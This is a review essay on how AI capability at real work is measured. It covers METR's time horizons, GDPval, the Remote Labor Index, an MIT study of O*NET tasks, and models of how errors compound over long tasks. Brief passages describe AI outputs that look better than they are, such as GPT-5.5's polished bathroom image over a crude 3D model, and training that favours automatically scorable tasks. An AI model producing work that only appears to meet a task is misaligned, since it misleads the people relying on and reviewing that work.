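This measure reflects an employer's decision better than the time horizon does, because it includes the price of the AI. It also counts partial improvements. But it covers only a single contest in which people had already found the easy gains, and METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

The second approach was to write longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one task, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found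 none of the tests useful. In another, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

On METR's chart, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. This is correct only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, an assumption built into METR's formula.

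Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI based on which systems succeeded at it, then fitted a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, relating that difficulty to the time the task takes a person. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour task was only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from 3 to 30 minutes required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

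To check that the flexible versions had not merely fitted noise, the researchers divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The flexible versions had lower average errors than the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the finding affects the interpretation of past progress more than the estimates of the latest horizons.

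Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each system an ability score based on its results on all the tasks. Like the ECI, this score has no units. When rescaled, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, with hours as approximate labels. This supports METR's ranking of systems and its finding of steady growth, but reduces the apparent advantage of hours over ECI points.

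The labels are even less certain for tasks longer than those METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, a small gain in ability could take a system from day-long tasks to month-long ones, but if it rises more steeply, that progress could take years. Anyone who extends the trend to month-long tasks has to assume how difficulty changes with task length in that range.

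### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

By early 2025 the best systems had time horizons of about an hour, yet employers had automated little hour-long work. Epoch AI gave three reasons: horizons differ greatly between fields, most work needs a success rate well above 50%, and real tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job. METR agrees with much of this, and its data help show how large each effect is.

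Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a two-hour horizon in software would then manage visual tasks of only one to three minutes. METR replies that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, which would mean that visual computer use reaches the same horizons as software, but later. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at the original rate of seven months per doubling, the delay would be three to four years. This estimate assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. If the rates differ, the gap would widen or close.

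For some kinds of work, human time may not predict AI success at all. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes an engineer. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success at understanding videos, and an MIT study found a weak link across a broad range of job tasks. A time horizon has little meaning where the link is weak, because the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, and a small change in its height can move the 50% point by hours.

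The second reason, reliability, also makes the horizon differ from the length of task that employers can delegate. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that 50% is a low bar and that METR's tasks would be more than hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview if METR required a success rate of 80% or 95%. METR responds to such criticism by saying that 50% and 80% horizons show very similar trends.

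That similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds because METR fits only two numbers per system, so the 80% horizon comes largely from the same curve as the 50% horizon. If β were the same for every system, the ratio between the two horizons would never change. Barry found that a shared β gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit. He also found that reasonable alternative curves could raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. An 80% horizon is a stricter standard, but METR's tasks measure it poorly.

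Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Kwa points out that people may intervene half as often but spend longer each time, because the system fails in more complicated ways. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and finishing the work themselves.

The third reason is that real jobs require knowledge that written instructions leave out. METR gives people and AI systems tasks that an outsider can complete without knowing a project's history. When Kwa and colleagues tried real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take one of those staff between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI systems' results were consistent with their horizons when task length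 was based on the contractors' times. METR therefore advises people to compare a system with a new hire or a freelancer rather than an experienced employee.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so artificial that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None of them involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the people whose completion times were used were a small and biased sample. Kwa accepts that a company's best engineers would be faster, but replies that errors in the timings have little effect on the growth rate, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

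METR's 2025 paper had tested part of the objection about realism. The researchers rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their scores improved at a similar pace on both. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that progress stops at tidy problems, but a limited one, because a program could score even the messiest of these tasks. The researchers also accept that progress may be slower on the full range of work in a software job.

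The gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance could also widen. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and any task that a program can score is suitable for such training. Kwa says this makes it hard to write scorable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance. METR has found that success drops substantially when people judge all of a system's work instead of running automatic tests on it. The benchmark does rank systems and track their progress on a useful kind of software work, so Witkin's claim that it reveals almost nothing is too strong. But automatic scoring is its least realistic feature, and developers' training favours tasks that can be scored this way.

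None of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that a system can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give, or that it can do the project alone. We can't tell from METR's tasks which it would be, and the difference matters a great deal to an employer.

Records from inside AI companies provide a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

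Assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours in the two bands, METR's formula converts these figures into rough 50% horizons of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is less than a seventh of the minimum METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May. The growth amounts to one doubling every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original seven months.

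Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of task that AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the claim that the chart overstates task length. As evidence that the gap is growing, Naam cites OpenAI's 80% horizon, which he says grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. The rough calculation above also shows slow growth in the 80% horizon, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but it has to extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down.

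### How closely horizons agree with the ECI

Epoch AI's launch estimate was about 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon. In the table above, the change from GPT-4 to o1 matches that estimate, as the ECI rose by 16.5 points while the horizon grew tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. From o1 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 7.3 points while the horizon went from 40 minutes to three hours, which is only 3.4 points per doubling. At 5 points per doubling, the ECI's recent growth of 14 points a year implies that the horizon doubles about every 130 days. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was faster, at 89 days, though Newsroom America gives four months as the usual figure for METR's chart.

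This agreement is fairly close, but it is weak evidence that either measure is right, since both have risen steadily over time. Coding is also prominent in both public benchmarks and METR's tasks, so a laboratory that trains its models harder on code will raise both numbers. The statistics are similar too, since Nguyen and Fithian's finding suggests that METR's horizons are close to an ability score from the kind of formula that Epoch uses. Most importantly, both measures come from tests of AI systems working alone, so their agreement is no evidence that either predicts productivity, revenue or jobs.

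The cases where METR's chart and the ECI disagree are more informative. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to leap ahead on METR's chart, but Marcus, citing a graph by Naam, says it was close to the existing trend on the ECI. The system may have improved more at long software tasks than at other work, or METR's tasks may have become too easy to measure it. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used the ECI when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in late 2026.

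Comparing systems released at about the same time would remove the shared trend, but METR's margins of error are too wide for that comparison. The leading systems of mid-2026 were within 1.5 ECI points of each other, which corresponds to a difference of about 23% in time horizon. METR's intervals have usually run from half the estimate to double it, and they are wider for the newest systems.

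## Job tasks judged by people who do the work

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR compared automatic tests with human judgement of code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes to three software projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate accounts for the fact that the maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The agents could not revise their code after comments, as a human programmer would, so the result applies to first attempts.

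Several groups have built benchmarks in which people judge how well AI systems do paid work. In February 2026, the best AI system scored 74% on one of the best-known benchmarks and 4% on another.

### GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan and colleagues chose them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client as a spreadsheet.

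Another professional from the same occupation then compares the AI system's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The blinding is imperfect, because some systems have a recognisable style and Grok's work occasionally included its name. The judgements are also noisy, since two experts agree only 71% of the time.

In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human version. Appearance affected these ratings. Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate but often lost because of formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to check how its files looked raised its win rate by five percentage points.

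The score has since risen quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, put GPT-5.2 Pro at 74% in February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Brand and Burnham considered GDPval closer to saturation than the other economic benchmarks they reviewed.

Work that loses on GDPval can still be useful. When other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version.

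Patwardhan and colleagues also converted win rates into time saved. On average, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. Suppose the expert asks the system once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If w is the win rate, the expected time in minutes is:

time = AI time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, taking about 4.5 minutes per task, and had a win rate of 39%. An expert who used it this way would take an expected 360 minutes per task, only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. The break-even win rate is about 28%, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

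With the same review time, GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% rate of outright wins would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast. Even a system that always won would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes on each review. The calculation makes AI look less useful by assuming that the expert can't reuse any part of a failed attempt, and more useful by leaving out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

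Patwardhan and colleagues also tested how much GDPval's detailed instructions help. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 had to work out where to find the data and what format to use, and its results got worse.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, built a test from real freelance projects instead of newly written tasks (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. After filtering, 240 projects remained, including product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and music. Each has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) and were worth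 $143,991 in total.

Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass, by majority vote among three evaluators. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time.

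The best agent in the first tests, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The completed projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper work. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of all AI deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. A common fault was a video far shorter than the client requested, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

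The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best automation rate was 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The test conditions had also improved. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. In the original tests, according to Brand and Burnham, they had one hour and little of the relevant software. Better conditions probably explain only part of the increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 4% after an earlier upgrade that included more time and software.

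The July update also shows why human judges are still needed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average pass rate on four older systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer systems, it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a judge has to open the model in the right software to notice.

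The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This makes it useful for choosing between systems, but its errors grew as the systems improved, so it is not useful for measuring progress. Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, in which an AI model compares the systems' work, could have the same problem. It also has no human work for comparison, so it cannot be used to measure how close AI is to professional quality.

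### Why tests of paid work disagree

Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor. Its tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The table compares the three benchmarks as of February 2026.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main kind of work | Research and writing | Finance, consulting and law | Design, video, audio and other media |
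| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | AI with a list of required facts | Human evaluators |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but its best score is less than half of GDPval's, so task length does not explain the differences in scores. One reason may be that APEX-Agents refined its tasks to make them hard for AI. Another may be that each task comes with a cluttered set of files, many of them about other clients or unfinished projects, while GDPval provides only what is needed.

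The kind of output better explains the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Most of its projects require images, sound or 3D models, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not check such work or correct their mistakes. The few successes in the first tests included written reports, code for interactive charts, and some simple audio and image jobs. The two benchmarks therefore seem to give similar results where their content overlaps. Their overall scores differ largely because the Remote Labor Index has many videos and technical drawings, while the other benchmark has many written documents.

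Neither headline score applies to work in general, so a forecast of freelance animators' income should use the animation projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a forecast of how insurers will prepare reports should use similar tasks in GDPval. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with practical usefulness. They think high scores would mean that people will delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI will replace whole jobs.

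None of these benchmarks has yet been shown to predict an outcome outside the test. The Remote Labor Index would be a good place to start checking, because its projects already have Upwork's job categories and prices. If automation rates are predictive, pay or the number of new jobs should later fall most in the categories where AI systems pass most often.

### A flat success curve

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, covers far more kinds of work than these benchmarks, but in less depth. It examines whether AI progress arrives as a "crashing wave", in which systems go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, or as a "rising tide", in which success rates rise slowly across all tasks.

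The study started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time on 62.6% of them. For each of these tasks, GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples that a worker might see on the job. The study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation read answers from five of 41 AI models, without being told that AI had written them. They gave 60,845 ratings, scoring each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A rating of 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits.

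By that standard, 60% of the answers were usable. The workers rated 49.7% as at least as good as an average worker's output, and 27% as better than it. Success depended only slightly on how long a task takes a person. For a task ten times longer, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which lowers a success rate of 60% by about 6.6 percentage points. When the researchers reanalyzed METR's data, they found a success curve four times as steep.

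The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the length of task that the models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months (about 82 days), slightly faster than METR's estimate of 89 days. The doubling time is this short mostly because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success rate corresponds to a large gain in task length.

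Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27 × log10(2), or about 0.08. At a success rate of 60%, that is a drop of only two percentage points, so a model that gains two points on every task doubles its horizon. If the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, the log-odds of success rise by about 0.36 a year. The table applies these figures to a model that starts with a 60% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks.

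| Human time | Success at the start | Success a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% | 74% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 68% |
| 15 hours | 53% | 62% |
| 33 hours | 51% | 60% |

The 60% horizon grows 22-fold, from 1.5 to 33 hours, while success on any of these tasks rises by only eight or nine percentage points. If the curve were four times as steep, the same yearly gain in log-odds would double the horizon only every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues make the same point about doubling times and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

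A flat curve also makes the horizon depend heavily on the chosen success rate. At 60%, the horizon was already 1.5 hours in 2024, but at 80% it never exceeded about five minutes during the study. An employer who needs four usable answers out of five would hardly have noticed the growth in the 60% horizon.

The researchers conclude that workers and governments will have several years to adapt, because AI is unlikely to go from failure to success on a whole group of tasks within one year. They project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030 if recent progress continues. They treat these rates as an upper bound, since growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

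But adoption could be sudden even if success rates rise gradually. Suppose employers start to use AI for a task only when its success rate reaches 90%. With the flat curve, 15-hour tasks would reach that level about a year and a half after 9-minute tasks. If the curve were four times as steep and the yearly gain were the same, the gap would be six years. Gradual gains give more warning about any single task, but they may also lead employers to start using AI for many tasks at nearly the same time.

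### How far to trust the MIT result

The study excludes work that GPT-4 classified as unsuitable for AI, and a language model had to be able to answer every example in text without outside files. The 60% success rate therefore applies to the written parts of jobs. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%. That figure may describe how well AI writes an inspection report, but repair workers spend much of their time on repairs. Legal work had the lowest rate, at 49.8%, although lawyers spend far more of their day working with text. Ranking occupations by these success rates would be a poor way to forecast which ones AI will change most.

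The task lengths are also uncertain, because they are the workers' own estimates, usually given after they had read the AI answers. Random errors in these estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculated that errors could explain the whole difference from METR's curve only if the median error were a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. They accept that errors may explain some of the difference.

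A more serious problem is that the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, or about two pages, even though many of the tasks supposedly took people longer than a working day. A person might spend those hours gathering facts that the prompt already supplied, in which case the model did a much shorter job than the recorded time suggests. The researchers reply that the limit rarely mattered, because 84% of the answers were under 600 words. But a model that is told the limit may write a shorter answer than it otherwise would.

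The workers in the MIT study also rated the answers without using them. A worker may rate a plausible plan 7 and discover its flaw only when carrying it out. They judged an invented situation from a short description, whereas the maintainers who reviewed AI code for METR knew the software and how other parts of it would depend on the change.

The other human-judged tests give mixed support for a flat curve. On the Remote Labor Index, success stayed level or rose slightly as the time people had needed increased, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon would fit the data poorly. But on GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The effect of task length seems to depend on the kind of work, as it did in the MIT data, where the curve sloped clearly downwards for engineering and computing but had no reliable slope for healthcare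 practitioners or production work.

### AI agents in charge of a business

All of these tests give an AI system one request and judge one result. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let an agent run a café. This tests much of what the benchmarks leave out, such as dealing with suppliers, staff and the results of earlier decisions. In Project Vend (2025), an earlier trial with Anthropic, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because customers persuaded the model to give discounts and it sold some goods for less than it had paid.

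Trials in which an AI manages a business are best read as case studies. A café's profit depends on its location, its prices and how many people come to see the AI, and there is no identical café with a human manager for comparison. A single business is too little evidence for a success rate or a trend, but it can reveal kinds of failure that a test designer would not have thought to include. A benchmark can then measure how common those failures are.

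### How much of the labour market the tests cover

GDPval covers 44 occupations, less than 5% of the 1,016 in O*NET, and is expensive to extend. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* estimates that GDPval's questions cost more than $500,000 to produce. The paper tries a cheaper method, in which one AI model writes realistic requests in the role of a worker and another judges the answers. This method cost under $1,000 and can cover every O*NET occupation.

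They then checked whether these occupation-specific tests predict GDPval scores for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, though two of the nine results were not statistically significant. Only three of the ten AI models in the paper were also in GDPval's first results, so the comparison may rest on few systems.

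The advantage of these tests over general benchmarks is probably modest, because AI models ranked similarly across different kinds of work. The paper includes tests for 143 work activities, built from real requests to chatbots. A single model was clearly ahead on 37 of them, and in 35 of those cases it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Employers can therefore use a general benchmark to choose a system for an occupation. It is less useful for judging how well that system does the work, which they need to know before they hand over a task.

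The benchmarks that developers use most are far from representative of the labour market. The paper cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2026), which found that mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. This mismatch matters less for forecasts of AI research, where much of the work is coding, than for forecasts of employment across the economy.

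Test designers leave out similar kinds of work in every occupation, so adding more occupations will not fully solve the problem. GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that need contact with the client, and the MIT study excludes tasks that require outside files. These exclusions make work easier to score, but they remove many of the tasks that are hardest to hand over to AI, so even a high average score across all 1,016 occupations could overstate how much of each job AI can do.

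## Whether long multi-step work is the main bottleneck

Some work is often said to be hard to hand over to AI because it is long. Valuable work, the argument goes, takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones. Errors accumulate over those steps, so a system that does well on short tasks fails on long ones. On this view, the length of task a system can sustain, its time horizon, limits its impact and should predict that impact better than other measures do.

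### Whether valuable work is long

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that because employers often pay people for their time, the value of an AI system may also depend on how long a task it can complete. Some paid work takes many hours, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which took people 29 hours on average.

But a long working day can consist of short, separate tasks. With 99% accuracy on each task, someone who answers 100 unrelated emails will get about one wrong, while someone who completes 100 dependent steps has only a 37% chance of a correct result. The argument about length applies only to the dependent steps. Epoch AI points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write them. Length may limit AI in software projects or scientific research, but it cannot explain why people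 still do so much short work.

### How errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody repairs errors, the chance of completing N steps is p^N. The table shows how quickly it falls.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
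| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from the formula ln(0.5)/ln(p). From each row to the next, the error rate falls by a factor of ten and the feasible task becomes ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on benchmarks of short tasks while the length of the tasks that systems can complete grows exponentially. A 100-question test would hardly distinguish 99.9% accuracy from 99.99%, so a short benchmark near saturation is a poor guide to performance on long work.

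### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), replacing steps with minutes of human working time. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however much of the task it has already completed. This constant chance of failure, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate, gives each agent a half-life, as with a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% time horizon.

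In this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing a two-day project.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Under the model, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, an agent reaches 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after it reaches 50%. Employers who need 99% success would then see the effects of progress years after the 50% horizon reaches the length of their tasks.

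Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two, but it fitted people less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though mixing people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

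### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and found no link between a model's κ and its size.

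This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate. His February 2026 paper, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The change greatly shortens the estimated horizons at high success rates. For a system with a two-hour 50% horizon, the constant rate gives a 99% horizon of 104 seconds. METR's formula, with the slope used in the earlier example, gives 36 seconds, and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 6 seconds. Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

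The failure rate in the overall data may also appear to fall only because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose the rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks of each length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The last column shows the results if all tasks instead shared one constant rate that matched the average at 30 minutes.

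| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | One shared constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |

The average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a single constant failure rate would predict, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like Hamilton's fit a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task just as well as a falling one, so the averages alone can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

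Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. In the table's example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 45% of the time, the same as the success rate for a single attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao shows that these two rates are equal for any such mixture of constant failure rates. If both one-hour attempts succeed more often than a single two-hour attempt does, the failure rate must rise on average, provided the attempts are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

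In METR's older data, the five strongest models did succeed twice more often than constant rates would allow. In the newer data, the result depended on which tasks Zhao included. When the analysis covered only tasks that people had timed, none of ten leading models showed a clear sign of a rising rate. Zhao also notes that longer tasks may contain disproportionately harder problems, which would look the same as errors compounding. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because METR never tests an agent on the same task at several lengths.

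### Experiments on long execution

Sinha and colleagues directly controlled the length of a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly every model got the first step right. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

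Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later, even in very large models. This effect, which they call "self-conditioning", would make errors accumulate faster than in the p^N formula. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it.

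The researchers then tested how many additions models could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per addition, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would let a model complete a task five times longer.

In practice, an agent would write a short program to do the additions. The scoring also gave no credit for correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long work in realistic settings.

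*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) extended this experiment with the small model Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning. The model kept a count as it processed 400 records, and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval once raised the count by ten, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Adding the correct count to each later message corrected the model's count within two steps every time.

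*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to compute a cryptographic code through 196 dependent tool calls, copying exact numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, close to the 14% expected if each step were 99% accurate. Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers stopped, so the true rate is probably between 20% and 62%.

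Newer systems still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes, reports that on one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as it did on short sequences. The same model's score dropped much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. The length of task an agent can handle therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself.

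### Repairing mistakes

An agent is much more likely to complete a long task if it can repair its own errors. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of its mistakes before they cause further damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent's work as clean, contaminated by an error the agent could still fix, or beyond repair. In this model, success on long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects contamination and returns to a clean state. The paper cites 2,518 records of agents at work, in which they often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion,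 though it calls this finding "directional" because of the small samples. It also reports that a small, inexpensive model can learn to locate the first mistake, and that this helps real agents complete their work.

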